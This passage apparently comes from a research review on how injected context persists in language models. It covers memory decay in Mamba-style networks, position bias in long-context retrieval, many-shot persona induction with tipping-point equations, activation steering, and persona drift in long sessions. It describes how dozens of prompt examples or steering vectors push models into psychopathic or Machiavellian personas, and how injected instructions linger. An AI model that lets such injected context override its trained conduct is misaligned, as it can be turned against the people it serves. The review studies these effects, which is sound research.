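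Herasimchyk and colleagues then compared the predicted influence with the measured influence in ten trained models on three collections of text. Matching the prediction to the measured profile would require moving influence by an average of 9 percent of the context length. Without residual connections, the figure was 62 percent, and with a fixed half-and-half mix, it was 60 percent. When they strengthened or weakened the attention part, the theory predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence about influence in contexts of 256 tokens, the length used in the main tests. They leave the connection between influence and retrieval accuracy for future work.

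### Fixed-size memory and exponential decay

*State-space models*, of which Mamba is the best known, are recurrent networks that update a memory h with each new token x. In a single channel of the memory, the update is

$$h_t=a_t\,h_{t-1}+b_t\,x_t,\qquad a_t=\exp(-\lambda\Delta_t).$$

The decay factor a_t is between 0 and 1, λ is a trained constant, and Mamba computes the step size Δ_t from the current token. The fraction of an early token's contribution that remains after ℓ further tokens is the product of the decay factors:

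$$\exp\Bigl(-\lambda\sum_{r=t-\ell+1}^{t}\Delta_r\Bigr).$$

This resembles the two-persona filter, which multiplies weak log-odds by 1 − 2e before each reply. A channel with a decay factor of 0.98 would discount correctly for a persona that switches 1 percent of the time, but a date of birth doesn't change, so it needs a factor of 1. Since Mamba has many channels and sets their step sizes separately, it could in principle keep the date while letting information about the persona decay.

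Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, prove that the influence of an early token falls at least exponentially with distance. Their theorem requires inputs within a bounded range, smooth update rules and decay factors strictly between 0 and 1. The guaranteed rate depends on the largest decay factor, and small differences in that factor matter enormously:

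| Decay factor per token | Half-life in tokens | Left after 8,000 tokens | Left after 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 693 | 0.03% | practically 0% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 45% | 0.005% |
| 0.9999996 | about 1.7 million | 99.7% | 96% |

Exponential decay can therefore be too slow to matter in any real conversation.

Image classification shows how strongly Mamba can favor recent input. Wang and colleagues fed networks small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and replaced either the first or the last 32 pixels with noise. Mamba's accuracy fell from 67.4 to 12.6 percent when the noise was at the end, but only to 65.8 percent when it was at the start. Noise at the start hurt a transformer more, lowering its accuracy from 58.0 to 44.7 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for noise at the end. In a search for one sentence in a long document, a Mamba model with 7 billion parameters also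 did worse when the sentence was near the beginning, while the transformer Mistral-7B did about equally well wherever the sentence was.

### When a recurrent network does not forget

Mamba can almost stop the memory's decay by setting the step size close to zero. Horbatko calls this "freeze time" and states that it fails if the average step size between two tokens stays above some positive value, because the first token's influence on the second is then exponentially small. To avoid this, the network has to identify, token by token, which text it can safely ignore. If relevant and irrelevant passages look alike locally, it may keep the wrong one.

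Some trained networks have channels that hardly decay. Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked about one of them (*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, 2025). The model recalled the first and last facts best. A small share of channels kept at least 70 percent of their early content through to the question, and many of these were in a single layer. When the researchers wiped these channels at the first fact, recall of that fact dropped sharply, while wiping the same number of random channels had little effect. So a network whose channels all decay exponentially can still favour early text if a few of them decay slowly enough.

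Slow decay can also be a defect. *Stuffed Mamba* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 8,000 tokens. Several channel groups still kept more than 99.7 percent of the first token's contribution after 8,000 tokens, the rate in the last row of the table. The models found a five-digit number almost perfectly within 8,000 tokens, but beyond 16,000 they did poorly or failed completely, even when the number was very recent. The old content had stayed in memory and interfered with everything else. If it had faded, recent numbers would have been the easiest to find.

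Two interventions support this explanation. Multiplying every decay factor by 0.9999 and weakening new entries reduced the damage at long lengths but somewhat worsened performance at short ones. Subtracting the faded contribution of all but the most recent tokens also helped. (Dudley and colleagues' construction for discarding data from before a change uses a similar subtraction.) So early text can persist in a network in a form that harms its answers and doesn't help them.

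Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to training, because a network whose memory can hold the whole training sequence can do well without learning to forget. In one training run on 512-token sequences, early versions of the model could handle longer inputs, but later versions lost this ability as their recall within 512 tokens improved. The shortest training length at which a model learned to forget grew linearly with the size of its memory. The longest context from which it could recover the five-digit number grew exponentially with memory size, probably because the surrounding text was repetitive and took up little memory. After further training, a model with 370 million parameters recovered the number with almost perfect accuracy from contexts of 256,000 tokens.

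A fixed-size memory must also lose something when the text is varied. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct a text from Mamba's memory alone. For the smallest model, the reconstruction's overlap with the original scored 98.6 out of 100 when the text was 4 tokens long and 66.6 when it was 256. Numbers were lost most often, with 50.8 percent missing for the smallest model and 22.7 percent for one about ten times larger. A Bayesian filter would do nearly the reverse, since a date or a price usually stays true while a mood changes. The second network may have missed information that was still in memory, so these figures are upper estimates of what Mamba lost.

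### Sliding windows and hybrids

To save computation, some transformers restrict certain layers to a *sliding window* of recent tokens. Information from older text can then reach the end only by moving forward from layer to layer. With a window of 4,096 tokens, information from the first of 100,000 tokens needs at least 25 such layers to reach the last position. Wu and colleagues prove that smaller windows weaken the bias towards the first token, but do not remove it in a deep enough network. Windows also create a preference for recent text. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) studies models that combine windowed layers with layers that see the whole context, and finds that this preference increases smoothly with each windowed layer.

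Other hybrids combine attention with a recurrent memory, so that the attention layers can look up tokens the memory has lost. Horbatko's design, Sessa, puts attention inside the recurrent update. Horbatko proves that, under explicit assumptions, a token's influence in Sessa can fall as slowly as $\ell^{-\beta}$, where $\ell$ is how many positions back the token is and β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a token 100,000 positions back would keep about 1/316 of its original influence, compared with 1/100,000 under uniform attention.

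*Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared the designs on the same task. Each model read ten documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. For each of 800 questions, the researchers placed that document in all ten positions in turn. The first three models in the table are similar in size and were trained on the same text, and the last two form a separate matched pair.

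| Model | Start minus middle (points) | End minus middle (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2.8B | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| Mamba, 2.8B | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | −1.8 | +10.5 |
| Mamba-2, 8B | +0.8 | not given |
| Mamba-2 with some attention layers, 8B | +2.7 | not given |

Only the transformer and the hybrid had a clear advantage at the start, as the theory of causal masking suggests. However, the difference between the two 8B models is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from −0.6 to 4.4 points.

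The result for Mamba also appears to conflict with Airlangga and colleagues' finding that Falcon Mamba recalls its first facts well. The studies used different models, tasks and prompts, and the prompt turned out to matter as much as the architecture. When Behera and colleagues put the question both before and after the documents, a state-space model gained a 10.3-point advantage at the start. A different template reduced the transformer's advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. If the question comes only at the end, it can't affect what a recurrent network stores from the documents, so putting it first should help. But putting it only before the documents gave an advantage of just 2.0 points, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

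### What current models retrieve from long contexts

The best-known evidence that position matters is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Liu and colleagues moved the relevant document through a list. GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, as *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. In that later paper, Li, Li and colleagues repeated this kind of test on newer models, with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. The largest models had gaps of up to 6.3 points in Arabic. Accuracy varied less with position for DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering.

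A gap of 2 points in this test may not reflect any effect of position. The gap is the best score minus the worst, so it can never be negative, and with 500 questions chance alone can produce a difference of a point or two. The task is also short, since 20 such documents fill only a small part of a modern context window.

*Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested much longer contexts. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into Balzac's novels at ten depths and ten context lengths, up to each model's limit. They then asked the models for facts the paragraph stated outright and for conclusions drawn from those facts.

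| Model | Maximum length (tokens) | Stated facts, all lengths | Stated facts, maximum length | Conclusions, maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 | 98.4% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 | 99.4% | 99% | 92% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 | 96.4% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 | 78.7% | 68% | 48% |

Gemini and DeepSeek found the stated facts almost equally well at every depth. Claude-4.5-haiku had a U-shaped profile, with only about half of its conclusions correct in the middle, and ChatGPT-5-mini dropped to about 80 percent at the halfway point. Gemini's score at a million tokens shows that a model need not forget a paragraph just because it is a tiny part of the context. Models with shorter contexts did worse, so length alone does not explain the failures either.

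Models sometimes appear to forget text when they are only declining to answer. When Ebrahimzadeh and Salili instructed ChatGPT-5-mini to answer "I don't know" if the text did not contain the answer, its score for stated facts at maximum length fell from 89 to 72 percent, although the text still contained those facts. A test that counts only correct answers cannot distinguish a model that failed to find the text from one that found it but withheld the answer because its confidence was too low. The persistence gap can distinguish them because it compares the probabilities of all answers.

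Some tests don't find a U-shape. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) places information in code collections of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and finds that most models do best when the information is at the end, especially in COBOL, an older programming language. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-405B answered about 60 percent of free-form questions correctly for Java, but only 40 percent for COBOL when the information was at the start.

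The preferred position can even change with context length in a single model. In the study of attention sinks, the standard small model, trained on 96-token sequences, did 10.9 points better at that length on answers near the opening than on those near the end. At 768 tokens the preference reversed, and the model found about 42 percent of the answers placed in the last tenth of the context but only about 21 percent of those in the first tenth. A persistence gap measured in a short conversation may therefore not hold in a long one, particularly beyond the lengths used in training.

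Training and positional encoding can largely offset this architectural tendency. In *LongCrafter* (2026), two open models retrieved a passage almost perfectly from any of five positions after training on questions whose evidence was spread through long documents. When trained on other long-context data, the same models got worse as the passage moved later, in one case falling to 40 percent. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) improves retrieval by adjusting the positional encoding to the question. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares few words with the passage, four open models gained 9.0 to 17.6 points on average.

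Accuracy by position still needs a baseline, because a model may know the answer without reading the document. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, corrects for this with the ratio

$$\frac{S_{\text{context}}-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{alone}}-S_{\text{none}}},$$

where the three scores come from the full context, no evidence, and the relevant passages alone. In Behera and colleagues' test, the transformer scored 9.1 percent without the relevant document and 64.0 percent with only that document. Its 5.2-point advantage at the start is thus about a tenth of everything the document could contribute.

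Even a corrected score measures only whether a model can retrieve an early statement when asked about it, which is narrower than persistence. The questions in these tests refer directly to the planted text, which gives attention a cue for finding it. An injected context can also change answers to questions that never mention it, and the size of that effect depends on how strongly the model weights the text as evidence.

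## How much evidence in a prompt moves a model's belief, and how much moves it back?

Someone can try to give a model a persona by filling its prompt with examples of the persona's answers. A few examples often have little effect, while a few dozen can change nearly every answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern with one equation for the persona's log-odds.

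### The belief dynamics model

Let b be the log-odds of the persona before any examples. It is negative for a persona whose answers the model rarely gives. If each of N matching examples counted equally, the log-odds would rise in proportion to N. Earlier studies had found that the benefit of further examples shrinks as a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the total by a discount proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$:

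$$L(N)=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. The persona's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−L)). α would be 0 for a Bayesian reasoner who treats the examples as independent.

The researchers tested the equation with five sets of 1,000 questions, one for each persona: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asked whether the model would make a particular statement. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B up to 128 examples, formatted as earlier exchanges in a chat, and then measured the probability of the persona's answer to a new question.

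On held-out data, the fitted curves correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98 for the Llama and Qwen models and 0.97 for Gemma. These data had the same personas and prompt lengths as the fitting data and differed only in the strength of a second intervention, described below. The equation therefore interpolates well, but this test doesn't show whether it can predict the probabilities for a new persona or a prompt with a thousand examples.

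### Tipping points

The persona becomes more likely than not when L reaches zero, which happens at

$$N^*=\left(\frac{-b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With the invented values γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5, the tipping point is 16 examples for b = −6 and 36 for b = −9:

| Examples | Log-odds, b = −6 | Probability, b = −6 | Log-odds, b = −9 | Probability, b = −9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.0 | 0.2% | −9.0 | 0.01% |
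| 4 | −3.0 | 5% | −6.0 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −1.5 | 18% | −4.5 | 1% |
| 16 | 0.0 | 50% | −3.0 | 5% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 82% | −1.5 | 18% |
| 36 | 3.0 | 95% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 64 | 6.0 | 99.8% | 3.0 | 95% |

The evidence accumulates smoothly, but probabilities near 0 or 1 barely respond to it. With b = −6, the first four examples and the next twelve each add 3 units of evidence, but the first four raise the probability by 5 points and the next twelve by 45. Someone who tried only four examples could easily conclude that examples don't change the model's belief.

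The flip is still gradual on an ordinary scale, taking 32 more examples to go from 5 to 95 percent. But Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over 100 random sequences of examples, so a single conversation can flip more abruptly than the average curve if different sequences flip at different points. The number of examples needed also depends on the model, and Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few.

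The second intervention is *activation steering*, which changes the model's internal activations directly. Bigelow and colleagues took the average difference between a layer's activations for persona-matching answers and for the opposite answers. They then added m times this difference while the model was running. Over a moderate range of m, the log-odds changed by a constant amount per unit:

$$L(N,m)=b+am+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

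The steering term am doesn't depend on the number of examples, so steering acts like a change to the prior term b. In the worked example, setting am to −3 moves the tipping point from 16 examples to 36, and setting it to +3 moves it to 4. This no longer holds when steering is strong. The probability of the persona's answer then drifts towards 50 percent whatever the prompt contains, probably because the activations no longer resemble any from training.

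### Descriptions, examples and repetition

The strength γ depends on the form of the evidence as well as its content. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, told models how often a coin lands on heads and then asked for the next flip. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent, whatever percentage the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better. Showing sample flips worked better than describing the coin, and as few as three flips helped considerably. Three flips would not have changed the estimate of a reasoner who trusted the description.

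Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) compared the size of models' updates with the exact Bayesian answer in *BayesBench*. They showed 100 coin flips, one per turn, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After h heads in t flips, a reasoner with no initial preference gives heads a probability of (1 + h)/(2 + t), so 15 heads in 20 flips should produce 0.73. The smaller models often stayed too close to one half, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Some models, mostly small ones, also gave visibly different answers when given the same flips in a single prompt, so an estimate of γ from a single prompt may not apply to a chat.

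Repeating a statement has a different effect from adding new examples. Hu and colleagues prove that the log-odds approach a finite limit as a prompt repeats an identical assertion more times, because once the copies dominate the context, one more hardly changes the average that attention computes. That limit may be too low to flip the answer. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, enough examples overcome any prior. Their examples each contain a different question, so the two results are compatible. But their data stop at 128 examples, and a curve that levels off much later could look the same up to that point.

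### What reversal costs

Suppose a prompt contains 16 examples of a persona, followed by examples of the opposite behaviour. How many opposite examples does it take to bring the log-odds back to b? Bigelow and colleagues used only prompts in which every example matched the persona, so this number can't be found in their data. The answers below are instead derived from three possible rules, with γ = 1.5 and α = 0.5 as before.

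*Discount by position.* Each example counts for what it adds to $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ at its place in the sequence. The first adds 1.5 units and the sixteenth only 0.19. The first 16 examples add 6 units in total, so M opposing examples must remove 6:

$$1.5\left(\sqrt{16+M}-\sqrt{16}\right)=6,$$

which gives M = 48. In general, cancelling N examples takes $(2^{1/(1-\alpha)}-1)N$ opposing ones.

Under the *net count* rule, only the difference between the numbers of matching and opposing examples matters, so M = 16. The appendix to Bigelow and colleagues' paper contains a formula of this kind for mixed prompts, which applies the discount to the total number of examples. On one-sided prompts, this formula gives the same curve as the position rule, so the existing fits cannot distinguish the two.

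*Recency.* Every new example multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a factor d below 1. The evidence cancels after

$$M=\frac{\ln(2-d^{N})}{\ln(1/d)}$$

opposing examples. For N = 16 and d = 0.88, M is about 5. It can never exceed ln 2 / ln(1/d), which is 5.4 here, even after a thousand earlier examples. Like the ceiling in the two-persona filter, the discount limits how much old evidence can build up.

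Returning a model's belief to even odds takes fewer opposing examples than cancelling all of the evidence. After 36 matching examples, the log-odds are 3, and reaching even odds again takes 28 opposing examples under the position rule and about 9 under the net-count rule.

### What experiments on order show

Coin-flip experiments support the recency rule. Gupta and colleagues gave models 100 flips of a coin that favoured heads 75 to 25 for the first half and tails by the same margin for the second. They fitted a filter that multiplies its old counts by d before adding each flip. The best-fitting d was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version and 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. By the formula above, cancelling 16 flips would take about 5, 1 and 6 opposing flips respectively. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, also found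 values below 1 for six models, using dice and a drifting average that each changed after 50 of 100 observations.

A value of 0.47 should not be taken literally. It implies a memory of about two flips, which can't explain why the model's estimates improved with longer sequences. Discounting is also not necessarily a mistake if the model's predictions allow for the coin changing. Both studies report stronger discounting after instruction tuning, except that Mistral-7B's value rose from 0.69 to 0.91 in Gupta and colleagues' data.

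In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) found reversal much harder. They trained small transformers to predict numbers from examples, then tested them on prompts that switched from a linear rule to a quadratic one. More linear examples before the switch meant larger errors after it. Each additional quadratic example reduced the error by less than the one before, especially after a long run of linear examples. This pattern resembles the position rule, although prediction errors cannot be converted into log-odds to check the ratio of 48 to 16.

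The difference from the coin experiments may come from training. Every training sequence in this study followed a single rule, whereas Dudley and colleagues trained their transformers on sequences with a change, and those transformers needed only several new examples to recover. In filter terms, a network trained without changes has learned e = 0, so old evidence keeps its full weight.

A single contrary example can also count for far more than a matching one. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, had models infer a rule, such as which arithmetic operation a symbol stands for, from up to eight examples. Corrupting one example reduced accuracy by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, depending on the example's position. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right answer to a wrong one on the arithmetic task, 81 percent of the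 wrong answers followed the corrupted rule. If only the net count mattered, seven correct examples should have easily outweighed one corrupted one. The equation may fail here because an arithmetic rule, unlike a persona, has no exceptions, so one counterexample is strong evidence against it.

For ordinary text, the order of the evidence matters, but not in a consistent direction. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) swapped the order of a correct text and a conflicting one in six test combinations and found effects from −11.4 to +55.6 points. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), evidence that confirmed a model's existing answer worked better when it came first, by 3.5 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) found that models given sources of different dates usually did better when the most recent one came last. The net-count rule predicts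 no order effect in these tests, and neither of the other two rules can explain effects in both directions.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) places the same piece of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral text in the other places. This design could distinguish between the three rules for a given model. Under the position rule with the values above, the evidence contributes 1.5 units in first place and 0.24 in last. Under the recency rule with d = 0.88, evidence in first place has only about a third of the weight it would have in last. Under the net-count rule, position makes no difference. Adding opposing examples afterwards would then directly measure how many it takes to reverse the belief.

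### Inference or copying?

A good fit to the equation doesn't show whether a model infers a hidden persona or rule or copies patterns from the prompt. Transformers contain *induction heads*, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely. This copying could also make accuracy rise along an S-shaped curve as copied patterns accumulate.

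Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, studied this with random walks among 16 nouns arranged in either a four-by-four grid or a ring. Each step moves to a neighbouring noun. Llama-3.1-8B sees only the sequence of nouns and predicts the next one. The researchers fitted a version of Bigelow and colleagues' equation in which more complex structures start with lower log-odds. The grid, which has 24 links compared with the ring's 16, did start lower and needed more context.

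They count this as evidence against copying, which they think would treat both structures alike. But a walk repeats each step less often on the grid. In 480 steps, each possible step occurs on average 15 times on the ring and 10 times on the grid, so a mechanism that needs several repetitions before it copies reliably would also learn the ring sooner.

Interventions give better evidence. In one, the researchers replaced the model's activations at the last word of a ring walk with those from a grid walk ending on the same word. After layer 30, this transferred 98.7 percent of the preference for grid neighbours. But only one of the model's 32 layers remains at that point, so the activations must already contain most of the finished prediction. The preference even extended to grid links absent from the ring walk, though the grid walk may have contained them.

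Steering is harder to explain by copying. The researchers averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over a separate set of walks and added it to the activations on new ring walks. This moved the model's preference 44.9 percent of the way to the grid, whereas random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels moved it less than 2 percent. The model seems to represent whether a walk is on a grid or a ring and to use that information in its predictions. The same direction had much less effect on particular links the model hadn't seen. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together.

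Simple copying is a less plausible explanation in Bigelow and colleagues' persona test. Each prompt ends with a new question, and the persona answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the other half, so repeating an earlier answer would not help. Whether a model copies or infers a persona also affects reversal. A model that has inferred a persona could discard all the old evidence at once when the persona clearly changes. If the model is copying, old examples would still compete with new ones wherever they match the current text.

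### Debate, reading and research

Geng and colleagues measured how far a model's answers shift in response to more natural contexts. In the debates, two models spent ten rounds arguing opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of a request that raised safety concerns. In the persuasion task, one model tried to convince the other, and the results below are for attempts that presented relevant facts. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, and in the research task they searched for material themselves. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model's stated position changed, followed by the percentage in which its chosen action changed. All six models date from 2025.

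| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
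| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |

Direct argument moved stated positions more than reading did, but the topics also differed, so the comparison is rough. In *The malleable mind* (2026), an AIhub summary, Geng writes that more capable models often shift more. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5 changed its stated position most often after persuasion but least often after research.

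Many of the changes in the models' positions after reading cancelled out. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent of its stated positions, but its share of conservative answers rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 after progressive ones. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4 percent, and its answers moved a net 4.5 points towards the text after both kinds of text. The net figures are the better estimate of a text's influence, since random variation between two answers would mostly cancel out.

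More context did not always produce a larger shift. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of persuasion from two to ten rounds, the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions continued to change. The shift from conservative texts grew between 5,000 and 80,000 tokens, while the shift from progressive texts usually came early or not at all.

Geng and colleagues also tried to identify which sentences caused the shift. Grok 4 changed its position in 90 percent of cases when given a selection of conservative texts, and still did so in 90 percent when they masked the 200 sentences most closely related to each survey topic. They conclude from this and similar tests that the overall framing of a text matters more than its statements on the topic. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 90 percent of cases when given only those 200 sentences. A tipping point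 could also explain these results. If either part of the text is enough to push the log-odds well past zero, removing the other part leaves the answer unchanged. Measuring answer probabilities could show whether the masked sentences had contributed.

All of these measurements come immediately after the debate or reading. Geng and colleagues leave open how long the shifts last and whether later conversation reverses them.

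## Do system prompts and personas wash out in long conversations?

In experiments on *persona drift*, researchers give a model a role or an instruction, let the conversation run, and check at intervals whether the model still keeps to it.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test in which two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. One copy might be told to answer with lots of joy and the other to always answer in French. The 100 system prompts covered languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and facts to remember. Each prompt came with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, for instance by estimating the probability that the text was in French. To test a given round, the researchers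 replaced the partner's latest message with the probe question and generated the reply again. They kept the probe out of the conversation itself so that it couldn't remind the model of its instruction.

Averaged over 200 conversations, adherence to the system prompt fell significantly within the eight rounds. The model also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it could only infer from the partner's messages. A Bayesian filter would do something similar if it treated those messages as evidence about how everyone in the conversation writes. LLaMA2 is an old model, so its rate of drift is unlikely to apply to current ones, but later studies also probe a copy of the conversation.

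### Attention to the system prompt

Li and colleagues suspected that the system prompt was losing attention. In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, they tracked the share of one attention head's weight that went to the system prompt during 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between replies. Simple dilution would also lower the share during replies, because with equal scores every added token reduces it, whoever wrote the token. To explain the pattern, they prove that in a simplified transformer the model's own tokens stay close to the narrow range of internal vectors that the system prompt occupies, whereas a partner's text can widen that range.

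Li and colleagues describe the finding as a co-occurrence, which doesn't prove that the loss of attention causes the drift. Anything else that grows with the conversation, such as the amount of text in the partner's style, could produce the same decline. They also measured drift in one model and attention in a single head of another.

They then intervened on attention directly with *split-softmax*, which replaces the system prompt's share of attention π with $\pi^k$, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down all other weights to match. With k = 0.5, a share of 4 percent becomes 20 percent. Adherence improved, but accuracy on a general knowledge test fell somewhat. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked about as well overall and better in later rounds. The split-softmax result shows that extra attention to the prompt can counteract drift, but this could be true even if lost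 attention didn't cause the drift. A more decisive experiment would hold the prompt's share of attention at its first-round level and check whether adherence still falls.

### Drift away from the trained default

A model without a system prompt also has a persona, the helpful assistant it learned to play in training. For drift from this default, the injected context is the conversation rather than the system prompt, and the clean run shows the trained persona.

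In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) study a direction in a model's activations that runs from the default assistant towards other characters. Another model played the user in 100 conversations per subject area, each with up to 15 turns. The activations stayed in the assistant's range in conversations about coding and writing, but moved much further from the default assistant when the user was working through emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI self-awareness. The turn limit was the same for every subject, so the subject probably mattered more than the length. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) relates this kind of drift to the behaviours that models settle into when they talk to each other.

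*ContextEcho* did find drift in coding, using 57 real sessions of up to 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied the context at various points, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded it. A judge model scored the answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the default assistant. An answer that disclaimed any preference scored 3, while one that chose Python and praised it scored 0. For comparison, a clean run replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the clean run's score minus the real session's.

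The researchers had 23 models read one session of 1,242 turns, the work of a Claude model, and 17 of them had a gap of at least 0.3. The gap appeared early in three of the four Claude models that the researchers tested more densely:

| Agent steps so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
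| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these values are uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so the differences after step 25 mean little. Overall, the values rise quickly and then plateau.

The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions. The average gap was 0.165 and was slightly smaller late in a session than early on. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the real history. The model therefore seems to respond to coding transcripts in general, rather than to particular events that accumulate.

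The size of the effect is much less certain than its timing. The average gap ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on which of five judge models scored the answers. The judges' scores consistently showed more drift in Haiku and GPT-5.5 than in Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. Among models added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6, so newer models are not consistently more stable.

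### Compaction and a single reminder

Compaction did not, on average, fully restore the default persona in these sessions, even though it removes most of the text that could have caused the drift. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of −0.03 (95 percent interval −0.074 to +0.019), while a full reset would have changed it by about −0.165. Compaction could still remove up to 45 percent of the average gap and be consistent with this interval. If almost any coding transcript shifts the answers, a summary of coding work may well do the same. These results concern the style of a model's answers and don't show whether a summary preserves an instruction that someone planted in the session.

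A short reminder had a much larger effect. *ContextEcho* inserted one scripted exchange of about 78 tokens, which told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrated a one-line answer. The placebos had the same structure but gave instructions on an unrelated matter. On ten sessions with Sonnet 5, the scores were:

| Inserted text | Score (0 to 3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
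| Placebo: terse note headings | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with demonstration | 2.91 |
| Reminder text twice, no demonstration | 2.99 |

The placebos produced between a quarter and almost half of the reminder's improvement. The rest isn't clearly a recovery of the original persona, since the reminder nearly states the answers to the questions. Opus 4.1 scored 0.88 after filler and 0.93 after the real session, so it hadn't drifted at all, yet the reminder raised its score to 2.77. That is far above its clean run, so the reminder acted as a new injected context rather than a cure for drift.

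On strict output formats that the reminder did not mention, Sonnet 5 complied in 82.1 percent of cases with no reminder, 90.2 percent with the reminder and 89.4 percent with a placebo. The reminder's content made no measurable difference on these formats.

The reminder was itself a new injection, however, and it lasted. Sonnet 4.5 still had the maximum score after 20 unrelated exchanges, and Sonnet 5 stayed near the maximum about 100 messages later. A restatement of the session's original goal faded over the same distance. Scores at the top of a scale can fail to show some fading.

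### Instructions over fifty turns

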